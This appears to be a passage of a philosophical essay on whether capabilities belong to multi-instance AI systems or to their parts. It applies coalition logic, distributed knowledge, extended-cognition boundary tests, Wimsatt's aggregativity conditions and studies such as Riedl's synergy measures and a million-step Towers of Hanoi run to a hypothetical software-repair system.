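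In Pauly's logic, a group "can" do something only if it succeeds whatever the others do, so a model that a filter can block couldn't guarantee harmful text even on its own. Adding the content filter to the group therefore takes away no guarantee, which is consistent with the logic's implication that adding members never reduces what a group can guarantee. Harding and Sharadin's "can" means success in some conditions, including conditions without the filter. The model therefore has the ability in their sense but not in Pauly's, and the two accounts agree about what will happen.

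In another way, Pauly's standard is too easy to meet. Every working combination lock has a sequence of turns that opens it, so by this standard anyone who can turn the dial can guarantee that the lock opens, even without knowing the combination. Most people would say that someone who doesn't know the combination can't open the lock. An ability that anyone can rely on seems to require the right information as well as the right actions.

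### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, has a way to describe information that a group has between its members. Suppose a company's backup job sometimes runs twice, and two workers in the repair system look into it. The first reads the settings file and learns *p*, that the server keeps local time. The second reads the scheduler's code and learns that *p* implies *q*, where *q* is that the backup runs twice on the night the clocks go back. There are four possibilities, and each worker can rule some of them out:

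| Possibility | First worker | Second worker |
|---|---|---|
| *p* true, *q* true | Possible | Possible |
| *p* true, *q* false | Possible | Ruled out |
| *p* false, *q* true | Ruled out | Possible |
| *p* false, *q* false | Ruled out | Possible |

Neither worker knows *q*, because each leaves open a possibility in which *q* is false. But only one possibility is open to both, and *q* is true in it, so the workers have what logicians call distributed knowledge of *q*. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the sets of possibilities that the workers leave open, the group has distributed knowledge of whatever is true throughout *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂.

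The definition of distributed knowledge uses only what each member can rule out, so it doesn't require a group mind. It doesn't require much of a mind in the members either, since computer scientists apply it to networks of processors, where "knows" means only that a processor's state rules out certain possibilities.

The workers can't use *q* until they communicate, because neither has both premises in its context. They would have distributed knowledge of *q* even if they had no means of contact, just as two strangers in different countries have distributed knowledge of many things that neither will ever act on.

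If the first worker writes *p* in the notes file, that one message is enough to let the second worker infer *q* and change the schedule. The second worker might still miss the connection, especially if the file contains several hundred other notes. But without any such channel, the system would have to rely on one worker happening to read both files. In this way, a text file could greatly increase the number of faults a system repairs, even though the file can't repair anything itself.

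Once the second worker has inferred *q*, it knows *q* by itself, so an individualist can say that the final knowledge belongs to one member, as Giere said of the plotter. But the ability to produce a working patch from the two files still depended on both workers and the notes file.

### A model with an answer key

A critic can say that this makes it too easy to count as having an ability. A language model with an answer key would also succeed reliably, but it seems wrong to say that it can do the task.

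Harding and Sharadin can exclude the crudest rigged case, in which the prompt contains the answer to one particular sum. The model repeats that answer even when the numbers in the question change, so it isn't trying to add. They use the same requirement, that the model be trying to do the task, to reject other background conditions rigged to produce success.

A complete answer key is harder to rule out. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so there are 8,100 sums of two of them. A model that could look up all 8,100 would pass the test, because it would answer 58 when 23 became 24 and would still answer 57 when "plus" replaced the plus sign.

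Harding and Sharadin accept a similar result for Kevin, their judge of Ming vases. They think he could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase. If he had memorised only the vases that one auctioneer sells, he would be able to detect forgeries in that job but would lack the general ability. Likewise, the model with the key can answer two-digit sums but not 123 + 234, while a system that adds column by column can add numbers of any length.

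The claim about the model with the key is therefore true but narrow, which seems acceptable, since a customer who only needed two-digit sums would be satisfied with the model. For software repair, no complete key is possible, because people keep writing new programs with new faults. An evaluator can therefore test the repair system on faults that appeared after the engineers finished building it. A system that works out its own patches might pass this test, but a library of old patches would fail.

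The charge is stronger if it is about which system has the ability. The key and a simple look-up program could answer every two-digit sum without the language model if someone typed in the numbers. In Barack and Jaegle's terms, this smaller system already has the disposition. The model contributes the ability to read a question in ordinary English, and saying that the combination can do arithmetic credits the model with more than this.

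### What the cognitive accounts add

If we can say what a system can do without calling it a thinker, the cognitive accounts must be useful for something else. They might explain the system's successes, predict its errors, or give us reason to expect success on new tasks.

A success rate does little of this. Jo and Wilson describe a model of ability from educational testing, in which each question requires certain skills. A test-taker with all the skills still gets the question wrong with some probability *s*, for a slip. One who lacks any of them gets it right with some probability *g*, for a guess:

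- Probability of success with all the required skills: 1 − *s*
- Probability of success without them: *g*

Suppose the repair system has all the skills needed for 80% of faults, and that *s* is 0.1 and *g* is zero. Its success rate is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Another system with a 72% chance of repairing each fault would have the same score. But if a customer's faults all needed a skill the first system lacks, it would repair none of them, while the second would repair 72%.

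Knowing how a system succeeds can also reveal that its success won't carry over to other examples. Harding and Sharadin describe BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that three simple rules could explain most of its success. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote new examples in which these rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell.

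AI evaluators have started to build this kind of explanation into their tests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and separates how capable a system is from how demanding each task is. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates the demands of each test question on several dimensions, then uses a model's results to estimate the model's level on each dimension. Evaluators can compare these levels with the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

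The dimensions often come from psychology. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the capabilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. The systems differed in overall level but had similar strengths and weaknesses. Language, social cognition and memory for facts were among the strongest dimensions. Planning and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) were among the weakest. These estimates suggest caution about giving such systems jobs that involve a lot of planning.

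Cognitive vocabulary is useful here because it divides tasks in ways that may help with prediction, but this doesn't imply that the systems have minds. An evaluator could estimate one profile for the whole repair system and another for one of its instances, and use both to predict successes, without taking a position on whether either thinks.

Unlike a profile, Hutchins's kind of explanation follows information through the parts. From it, we should expect the repair system's verifier to miss damage that the program's tests don't cover. We should also expect several workers to make the same mistake at once, because a false statement in the notes file could mislead every worker that reads it. An engineer can make both predictions by tracing files, without calling the process cognition.

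The stronger claim, that the system as a whole is a cognitive system, would be more useful if findings about individual thinkers also held for the system. To test for confirmation bias, an experimenter could give the repair system the same ten pieces of evidence about a fault in different orders, starting a new instance to read each piece and update the notes. If the diagnosis usually depended on which piece came first, the system would have a bias about the whole sequence, even though no instance had directly seen more than one piece. The engineer might still explain the result by how earlier notes affected later ones, but someone who thought of the system only as a device with a 72% success rate would have had little reason to run the experiment.

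## Where does the system end?

So far, "the repair system" has meant the parts the engineers happened to connect: a planner, three workers, a notes file, a verifier and a search tool. It has not included the servers, the power supply or the web pages that the search tool finds. Anyone who ascribes a capability to the system needs a reason to draw the line there. Philosophers have proposed several tests of what belongs to a cognitive system, mostly to decide whether a person's mind includes things like notebooks. Five of these tests give different results for the repair system.

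### Where interaction thins out

Hutchins's rule is that a cognitive system ends where interaction drops off sharply. When a bearing taker lines up an alidade with a church, he and the degree scale briefly form one system. As the work moves on, the system's parts change. This makes it hard to identify the owner of a standing capability, which lasts longer than these momentary systems.

The philosopher John Haugeland proposed a similar rule, based on earlier work by Herbert Simon. Kaplan (2012) calls it the bandwidth criterion in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*. Haugeland divides a system into components at its interfaces, the points where interaction is simple, reliable and well defined. A resistor is a component of a circuit because it affects the rest only through its resistance, so an engineer can swap it for any other resistor of the same value. Haugeland thought that a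 brain and a hand were not separate components, because an enormous number of nerve pathways connect them.

Only a few digits at a time pass along the navigation team's telephone line, as Blomberg objected. The density test therefore divides the team into two systems at that line, although Hutchins uses the same test to argue that the team is one system.

Instances that exchange only text have the same problem, probably in a more extreme form. Suppose a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, so one token carries at most about 17 bits of information. Suppose also that, for every token, each of the model's 80 layers passes on 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each. That makes about 10 million bits inside the model, roughly 600,000 times as many as in the token it produces. These figures are only illustrative, but clearly far less information passes between instances than within them.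 Haugeland's point about resistors applies too. An engineer could replace a worker with a new instance that has the same text in its context, or even with a human programmer who types into the notes file, and the rest of the system could carry on as before.

A supporter of the test could look for a second, smaller drop around the whole system. The instances exchange notes and test results many times during a repair, while only one fault report comes in and one patch goes out. But the workers also read the faulty program, which may contain far more text than the notes. Whether there is a second drop therefore depends on whether the program is inside the system, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

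Density may also be the wrong thing to measure. Kaplan repeats an example of Clark's, in which many computers work together on one large calculation. However fast their connections are, they are still separate computers that someone can unplug and reconnect. A strong connection also doesn't make one thing part of another. If it did, the power station would be part of the repair system.

### What an agent can rely on

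Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it and believes what he reads in it. Their conditions require us to choose an agent first, but they don't depend on how much information passes between the agent and the resource. If we choose the planner, the notes file fits the conditions well, because the planner reads it in every run and mostly accepts what it finds. The verifier also fits them well if we drop the condition that the agent must have accepted the information in the past. The search tool fits them poorly, since only the workers use it. The planner relies on a worker's notes but not on its untested patches, so a worker is at most partly included.

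Apart from the difficulty of choosing a centre, the trust condition has the odd consequence that using a resource more carefully can exclude it from the system. Suppose an engineer instructs the planner to check every note against the code before relying on it. The system might repair more faults, but the planner would no longer trust the notes automatically, so the notes file would no longer count as part of the system.

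### Parts that keep turning up together

Rupert thinks that intelligence is mainly a matter of flexibility, and that people are flexible because they have many mechanisms that can work together in different combinations. His test looks for mechanisms that regularly contribute together to many kinds of behaviour. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. List the mechanisms that have made a distinctive contribution to any kind of intelligent behaviour. "Distinctive" excludes oxygen, which contributes to everything the body does.
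2. For each kind of behaviour and each set of mechanisms, find the probability that some of the set contribute, given that all the rest of the set do.
3. Rank these probabilities and find the gap between the high ones and the low ones.
4. Count how many times each mechanism appears above the gap.
5. Rank the mechanisms by this count and find the gap again. The mechanisms above it make up the cognitive system.

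With *n* mechanisms, there are 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 probabilities for each kind of behaviour. Four mechanisms give 50, and the repair system's seven parts would give 1,932.

Pairs are enough to show how the test works. Suppose again that the owners also use the repair system to write documentation and to plan releases. The planner, the workers and the notes file contribute to every run. The verifier contributes to every repair but to nothing else. The search tool contributes to 30% of repairs, all of the documentation and none of the release planning. If the notes file contributes to a repair, the verifier certainly does too, but the probability that the search tool does is only 0.3. Counting every pair in which one part's contribution makes the other's certain gives these totals:

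| Part | Repair | Documentation | Releases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, notes file and each worker | 11 | 10 | 8 | 29 each |
| Search tool | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Verifier | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

In repairs, for example, the notes file appears twice with each of the five other parts that always contribute, once in each direction. It appears only once with the search tool, because every repair that uses the search tool also uses the notes file, but some repairs use the notes file without the search tool.

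The largest gap is between 29 and 16, so the test includes the planner, the workers and the notes file. It excludes the verifier and ranks it below the search tool, even though the system loses 21 points without the verifier and only two without the search tool. Rupert wants to find the stable system behind many kinds of behaviour, so this result isn't a mistake by his standards. But it makes his test a poor guide to which parts of the system help repair software.

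The test also requires the subject to have shown a reasonably wide range of behaviour. Rupert says that "all bets are off" for a subject that hasn't. Strictly, then, we can't use the test to judge a system that only repairs software.

Clark objected that Rupert's test might break up a mind made of separate modules that hardly interact. Rupert replies that the mechanisms don't have to interact at all, just as two people may tend to give to the same charity without meeting. So under his test, unlike the density test, the thin text channel between instances doesn't count against treating them as one system.

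Another objection, from the philosopher Colin Klein, matters more for AI systems. Light makes a distinctive contribution to nearly everything people do by sight, so the test seems to count light as part of the mind. Rupert answers that a cognitive system consists of lasting, individual mechanisms, and no single photon contributes repeatedly. But a worker instance that exists for only one run doesn't contribute repeatedly either. The worker's role might belong to the system, because some instance fills it every time, even though no single instance lasts.

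### Changing the part and changing the task

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test based on how neuroscientists find the parts of a mechanism, and Kaplan applied it to the limits of cognition. It is called mutual manipulability. If φ is what the part does and ψ is what the whole does, the part belongs to the mechanism when both of these hold:

- **From the bottom up:** an intervention that changes φ also changes ψ.
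- **From the top down:** an intervention that changes ψ also changes φ.

Kaplan illustrates this with research on touch. In the 1960s, experimenters applied vibrations to monkeys' skin and found neurons that fired in time with them, so engaging the monkeys in the task changed what the neurons did. Decades later, another team trained monkeys to compare two vibrations, then replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of those neurons. The monkeys compared the frequencies as well as before, so changing what the neurons did changed what the monkeys perceived.

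Kaplan then turns to an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. They kept looking back at the pattern instead of memorising it. When they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, copying took about three times as long. He concludes that supporters of extended cognition have an objective reason to count the eye movements as part of the process. He classes gravity, however, as a background condition, because doubling or halving it changes how accurately people reach for a target, but reaching does nothing to gravity.

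In the removal figures, the repair system's success rate falls without the notes file and also without the verifier, so both parts pass the bottom-up half of the test. They also pass the top-down half, because giving the system a new fault changes what the instances write in the notes file and which patches the verifier tests.

The power supply seems to pass this test as well. Cutting it stops all repairs, and a busy server draws more current than an idle one. Kaplan deals with similar cases by asking what happens when an experimenter increases the supposed part. Depriving someone of oxygen stops them recognising objects, but making their lungs work harder doesn't make them better at it. Doubling the available current wouldn't lead to more repairs either. Adding a true and useful note to the notes file or giving the verifier better tests probably would.

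The search tool is harder to judge, because a two-point gap could be chance. If the engineers tested each configuration on its own random sample of faults, they would need about 4,100 faults per configuration for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error. They could use fewer by testing both configurations on the same faults.

The table of results has no row for removing one worker, and such a row might not show what that worker contributed. If the other two workers took over its tasks, the success rate could stay at 72% even though the removed worker had been doing a third of the work. Craver and his colleagues acknowledge the same problem with kidneys, since a person who loses one can get by with the other. An engineer could instead give one worker bad instructions and see whether the patches get worse.

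Kaplan says that failing the test doesn't show that something lies outside the system, because passing is sufficient for being a part but not necessary. Yet he classes gravity as background because it fails the top-down half of the test. These claims conflict, and if he keeps the first, the test can be used to include the notes file but not to exclude anything.

### Intervening on a whole

Craver required ideal interventions. An ideal intervention on the whole would affect the part only by changing what the whole does. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, explain why critics think this is impossible. What a whole does depends on what its parts do, so anything that changes the whole must also change some of its parts directly. In the repair system, for example, an engineer who wants to change which fault the system is working on has to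 give a new report to the planner, which is one of the parts.

Craver and his colleagues replied in 2021 by treating the whole's performance as a process with an input and an output. An experimenter who wants to engage the process only has to change the input. They say that three results are together enough to show that something is a part:

- Starting the process while suppressing the part changes or prevents the output.
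- Stimulating the part produces the output.
- Starting the process and getting the output also activates the part.

The part must also do the same kind of thing, to a similar degree, in all of these experiments. This test suits the repair system well because the fault report is the input, the accepted patch is the output, and an engineer can watch or alter everything that passes between them.

Baumgartner and Casini respond that this gives up what made Craver's original idea interesting. He wanted to describe a special relation between wholes and their parts, but finding out what lies between an input and an output is ordinary causal research. The new version also explicitly gives only a sufficient condition. They argue that this biases it towards the extended mind, since it can never show that a notebook is outside the system, and they find it odd that Gillett et al. (2022) recommend it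 to both sides as a way to settle the debate.

They also construct an abstract case in which something passes all the experiments without carrying influence from the input to the output. A search tool with two modes could do this. In one mode, it always fetches the same standard pages, and the workers use them. In the other, it looks up the particular fault, but the scaffold discards the results. Experiments in the first mode show that the tool affects the patches, and experiments in the second show that the fault affects the tool. Yet no information about the fault reaches a patch through the tool. An engineer can avoid this error by keeping the mode fixed, blocking the other routes from report to patch, and checking whether changing the report still changes the patch.

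Whether the relation is special hardly matters to someone who wants to know what repairs the software, because a part that carries information from the report to the patch does some of the repairing. The bigger problem is that the test cannot exclude anything.

In *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, Krickel argues that the original test can survive the objection about interventions but includes too much. Someone finding their way out of a maze moves their legs and can't get out without moving them, so their legs pass the test, but nobody takes this as evidence that memory extends into the legs. Krickel proposes that a part is cognitive only if it passes the test and isn't specific to one behaviour. In the repair system, the program that saves edited files to disk is comparable to the legs, because no repair could happen without it but it doesn't help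 work out what the repair should be.

### Influence in both directions

In *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, Palermos requires agent and tool to influence each other continuously. Unlike Kaplan, he treats his condition as necessary as well as sufficient, so it can exclude cases. These may include shopping lists and directory services, because their users don't interact with them in both directions. He argues that the condition prevents cognitive bloat.

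The verifier is the best candidate for this kind of interaction. It reports which tests a patch fails, a worker revises the patch, and the verifier reports on the revision. The search tool is more like a directory service. The notes file never responds to anything itself, but it serves as the channel for a loop between two instances, in which a worker's note may lead the planner to write a new task, which changes what the worker does next.

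The requirement that parts interact continuously is hard to apply to AI collectives. Instances take turns, and a note may sit unread for several minutes, so on a strict reading no two parts of the system meet it. If repeated exchanges are enough, then a worker that needs ten attempts at a task is part of the system, but one that succeeds on the first attempt may not be.

*From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* connects this test with Craver's by arguing that mutual manipulability is itself an instance of continuous two-way causation, and that in some systems a cause can also be a part. But the two tests can disagree. If a larger experiment confirmed the two-point loss, the search tool would pass Craver's test but still count as a directory service under Palermos's.

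### The verdicts

In the table below, the test of access and trust treats the planner as the agent. The test for co-contribution uses the three kinds of task, and the test for two-way influence uses repeated exchanges. The test for density draws the boundary where density drops most steeply.

| Test | Notes file (72% → 40%) | Verifier (72% → 51%) | Search tool (72% → 70%) | One worker (not measured) |
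|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of interaction | Out | Out | Out | A separate system |
| Access and trust | In | In | Out | Its notes, but not its untested patches |
| Co-contribution | In | Out | Out | The role, but not the instance |
| Mutual manipulability | In | In | Undecided | Undecided |
| Two-way influence | Only as a channel | In | Out | In, if it exchanges several messages |

No test clearly includes the search tool. The tests disagree most about the verifier. Mutual manipulability includes it because the system repairs fewer faults without it, while co-contribution excludes it because it does only one job. Both verdicts are reasonable, because mutual manipulability is about a particular task and co-contribution is about what stays the same across tasks.

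Hvorecký and Miłkowski argue that embedded and distributed theories of the mind differ in more than wording. Their example is that bowlers who get a strike smile more when they turn to their friends than when they face the pins. An embedded theory explains how the surroundings affect a bowler's emotion, while a distributed theory explains an emotion that the bowler and the friends share. Because the two theories explain different things, researchers using them will look for different causes.

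### Naming what was tested

An evaluator can avoid most of these disagreements by describing the whole arrangement. Writing only that "the model repaired 72% of faults" assumes a boundary without stating it. The report should also name the model's version, the prompts, the number of instances, the verifier's tests, the search tool and the budget for each fault. Readers can then draw the boundary where they choose, including around whatever stays fixed across evaluations, as Harding and Sharadin suggest.

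The notes file needs more care because its contents can change during the evaluation. If nobody empties it between faults, the instances that work on the hundredth fault can read notes about the other 99. Whether the system learned during the test or was given better equipment for later faults depends on whether the file counts as part of the system. Either way, an average of 72% could come from a steady rise from 60% to 84%, and in that case a customer who starts with an empty file should expect 60%.

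The evaluator should also name the search tool, even though no test clearly includes it. If someone has published a fix for one of the test faults, a worker could find and copy it. The two-point difference suggests that copying rarely determined success here, but it might on a set of older, better-known faults.

If the owners later replace a part, the removal figures are a better guide than any of the five boundaries to whether the old result still applies. A new search tool would probably make little difference on similar faults, unless it were much better. A new verifier would be a good reason to rerun the whole evaluation.

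## When is a capability the whole's and not a part's?

Listing the parts of the repair system doesn't show whether its capability is more than the sum of theirs. A pile of bricks weighs more than any brick in it, but its weight is just the bricks' weights added together. A stone arch can carry a load across a gap because of how its stones are arranged, and the same stones in a heap couldn't.

### Piles and arches

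The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed four conditions that separate these cases. A property of a whole is aggregative if it meets all of them:

- **Swapping:** the property stays the same when parts trade places or similar parts replace them.
- **Number:** adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property.
- **Regrouping:** the property stays the same when someone takes the whole apart and puts it back together from different groups of parts.
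- **No interaction:** the parts don't help or hinder one another in ways that affect the property.

The weight of the bricks meets all four conditions, while the arch's ability to carry a load meets none. The wedge-shaped stone at the top won't work at the bottom, and removing one stone brings the arch down rather than slightly weakening it. Half an arch can't stand, and each stone stays up only because its neighbours press against it.

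Theiner, Allen and Goldstone argue for group cognition by describing groups whose ability to remember or solve problems depends on how the members interact. They call these abilities emergent in Wimsatt's sense, meaning not aggregative. An arch isn't aggregative either, so being non-aggregative can't be what makes an ability cognitive. To show that the groups' abilities are cognitive, they point out that we already ascribe remembering and problem solving to individuals.

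Wimsatt thought that very few properties meet all four conditions, so most properties are emergent in his sense. He also meant emergence to be compatible with explaining a whole by its parts and their arrangement, as an engineer would explain an arch. His conditions therefore can't refute Ludwig's individualist explanation of what teams do, but they can help us work out which of a group's abilities depend on its organisation.

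### Remembering who knows what

Suppose Maya remembers the family's birthdays and Tom remembers when the car needs servicing. Each also knows which of these the other keeps track of, so either can find out what they don't remember by asking. In 1985, the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed the idea of such a shared system and called it a transactive memory. It consists of what each person remembers, what each knows about who remembers what, and the exchanges in which they use and update both.

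Psychologists later applied the idea to teams at work. Diane Liang and colleagues found that groups whose members trained together recalled more of a procedure and made fewer errors than groups whose members had the same training separately. A team-building exercise did not close the gap, so getting to know one another doesn't seem to explain it. Richard Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky found that performance also improved when people were given a ranking of their teammates' skills, even though they couldn't talk beforehand. The benefit seems to come from knowing whom to ask, however people learn it.

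Transactive memory is not aggregative. If a stranger who knew just as much about the car replaced Tom, Maya wouldn't know what to ask him. Dividing a team of four into two pairs could separate the people who need a fact from the person who remembers it. The members also interact, since one member's question prompts another's memory.

The repair system's notes file is more like a shared diary, because every instance can read the notes without knowing which one wrote them. An engineer could give the system a transactive memory by having the scaffold keep a list of which worker has read which part of the program, so that the planner could send each question to the right worker. Swapping a worker for a fresh copy of the same model halfway through a repair would then make a difference, even though the parameters are the same, because the planner would send questions to an instance that had read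 nothing.

### Two bits and one answer

Information theory gives a more exact way to describe what parts have only in combination. Suppose two workers each hold a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the task is to say whether the bits differ.

| First worker's bit | Second worker's bit | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

The information that *X* carries about *Y* is the amount by which learning *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*:

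*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* beforehand, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know *X*. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an uncertainty of 1 bit. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the workers' bits and *Y* is the answer, then:

- **First worker alone:** a worker who sees a 0 still has even odds of yes and no, and so does one who sees a 1. So *I*(*X*₁; *Y*) = 1 − 1 = 0.
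- **Second worker alone:** the same reasoning gives *I*(*X*₂; *Y*) = 0.
- **Both together:** the two bits settle the answer, so *I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = 1 − 0 = 1.

The whole bit of information is synergy, meaning information about an outcome that parts carry jointly and that none carries alone.

A group can need all its members without having any synergy. Suppose a lock has a code of two random bits, and each of two workers knows a different one. Neither can open the lock alone, but together they have two bits of information about the code, which is exactly the sum of what they have separately. If both workers knew the whole code, their information would be redundant, and either could open the lock.

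Like distributed knowledge, synergy exists whether or not the workers ever communicate.

### Ten instances guess a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of instances playing a guessing game. Each player names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The players can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

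Players who all follow the same strategy get stuck. Suppose ten players have a target of 87. If everyone guesses 8, the total of 80 is too low, and if everyone then guesses 9, the total of 90 is too high. They can win if seven guess 9 and three guess 8, but nobody can tell them who should guess which.

Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 instances with each of three prompts:

- **Plain:** the rules, with advice to keep guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
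- **Persona:** the same, plus an invented character for each player, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- **Theory of mind:** the persona prompt, plus an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

One of Riedl's measures compares the whole group with its members:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

*V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, and *X*ₖ,ₜ is how far player *k*'s guess is from an equal share of the target. *S* is positive when the group's current error carries more information about its next error than the sum of what each player's guess carries separately. The measure can miss synergy because the sum counts information shared by several guesses more than once.

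A second measure estimates synergy for each pair of players, meaning the information about their next guesses that is available only from both current guesses together. A third estimates how much information three players' guesses carry about the group's next error, and whether this is more than the most informative pair among them carries. Riedl compared the scores with those from data shuffled to break the links between players or between rounds.

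Groups with all three prompts showed signs of synergy, but the evidence is much clearer for the groups together than for any single group. On the measure *S*, about 3.5% of groups passed a significance test that around 5% would pass by chance, although the corrected scores were above zero overall. On the measure for pairs, about 32% passed.

The theory-of-mind prompt made players differ from one another more consistently. Three players' guesses reliably carried information about the group's next error only with this prompt, and even then they carried no more than the guesses of the best two. Riedl interprets this to mean that the players coordinated by aligning with the group's overall result, without any more complex pattern among three of them.

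But the prompts made no significant difference to how often GPT-4.1 groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had both. Riedl attributes this to a group's need for shared goals as well as different contributions. The theory-of-mind prompt's estimated effect on success through increased synergy fell just short of statistical significance.

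A group can have synergy without having any capability that a single member lacks. Riedl doesn't claim that a group plays better than a single instance, and that claim would be hard to support. One player who could name the total directly would find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. The game is difficult only because ten players have to find the number without talking. Riedl also warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition, since it occurs in much simpler systems.

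### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that a system of many instances solved a problem that no single agent could. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, language models that tried to write out the whole solution almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

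Their scaffold gives each instance a single move. The instance receives the disk positions and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new positions, which the scaffold passes on. For each move, several instances answer separately until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. The scaffold throws out answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because these are wrong more often. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, the system finished the puzzle without an error.

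The arithmetic shows why voting was so important. Assume that an instance gets each move right 99.8% of the time and that errors are independent. The chance of getting through the puzzle with one answer per move is

0.998^1,048,575 ≈ 10⁻⁹¹²

With voting, the worst case is that all the wrong answers agree with one another. The right answer might then win by 3 votes to 0, 4 to 1, 5 to 2 and so on. For every order of votes in which it wins, there is a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The two orders differ only in that three right votes have become wrong ones, so the odds in favour of the right answer are

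(0.998 ÷ 0.002)³ = 499³ ≈ 124 million to one

The chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right is therefore

(1 + 1/499³)^−1,048,575 ≈ 0.992

A lead of three gives a 99.2% chance of a perfect solution and requires about three answers per move. A lead of two would give only about a 1.5% chance.

Real errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Both were wrong much more often when the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. One move took 18 votes because some instances read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

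Voting can't correct an error that most of the voters make. If instances got a particular move right 40% of the time and made the same mistake the rest of the time, the right answer would win the vote about 23% of the time. A single move like that would probably ruin the solution.

### Who solved the puzzle?

People supplied the solving procedure. Every prompt contained the same two rules:

1. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
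2. If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which includes coming up with a strategy, from execution, which means carrying it out, and they set out to test only execution. They add that models usually suggest the strategy used in the million-move run when nobody gives them one. But the run itself is not evidence that the system could have found that strategy.

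The result therefore shows that the system can follow a known procedure for a million steps without an error. This is narrower than the claim that it can solve million-step problems. We could count the rules as part of the system, since they are in its prompts, and then the system can solve the puzzle. But much of its success would be due to the rules, because anything that followed them reliably would solve the puzzle too.

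The claim that no single agent could do this also depends on which tools the agent may use. Meyerson and colleagues gave the models no tools, though they accept that a program can solve the puzzle. An instance that could write and run code might solve it with only a few lines.

They also let instances do some of the planning. In a small experiment on multiplication, some instances proposed ways to split a problem into simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, doing better than a single agent on both. This is better evidence that a system could both divide up a problem and carry out the steps, though multiplication, too, has well-known methods.

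### Voting and dividing the work

The system votes on each move and divides the puzzle into moves, and Wimsatt's conditions give different results for the two:

| Condition | Voting on one move | Dividing the puzzle into moves |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping | Met, since any copy can cast any vote | Met by the instances, which are copies, but not by the moves, which must come in order |
| Number | Met, since more votes only make the answer more reliable | Not met, since leaving out one move ruins the solution |
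| Regrouping | Not met | Not met |
| No interaction | Met, since voters don't see one another's answers | Not met, since each instance starts from the positions that the last one reported |

Voting fails the regrouping condition because a majority of majorities can differ from a simple majority. Suppose that five of nine voters are right, and the nine are split into three groups of three. If one group has three of the right voters and the other two groups have one each, the right answer wins only one group out of three.

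Regrouping the moves has a much larger effect. If each instance had to make 1,000 moves and the scaffold compared whole sequences, a sequence would count as a vote for the right answer only if all 1,000 moves were right. With the same accuracy and lead of three votes, this would cost about seven times as much as voting on single moves, according to the paper's cost formula. With 10,000 moves per instance, it would cost about 490 million times as much.

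Theiner's *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition* describes golden shiners, small fish that prefer dark water. A single shiner is barely better than chance at staying in the dark, because it only swims more slowly where the water is darker and can't tell which way the shade lies. But shiners also stay close to their neighbours, so when some of them slow down in a dark patch, the rest of the shoal turns towards it. The shoal can therefore follow moving shade, which no single fish can do.

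Honeybees looking for a new nest do something closer to voting. Each scout can judge a site by itself, though not very accurately, and many scouts together choose well because their errors tend to cancel out. Theiner compares this to Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which a majority is more reliable than its members if they judge independently and each is right more often than not.

Voting on a move is like the bees' decision, because it makes the group more reliable than one instance at something each instance can already do. The long chain of moves is more like the navigation team's position fix, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Without voting, dividing the puzzle would still leave a 10⁻⁹¹² chance of success. Voting on complete solutions wouldn't help either, because there would almost never be a correct one to vote for. If a single instance without tools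 can't finish the puzzle, the capability to finish it belongs to the combination of voting and division, together with the rules in the prompt.

### When the group has every fact

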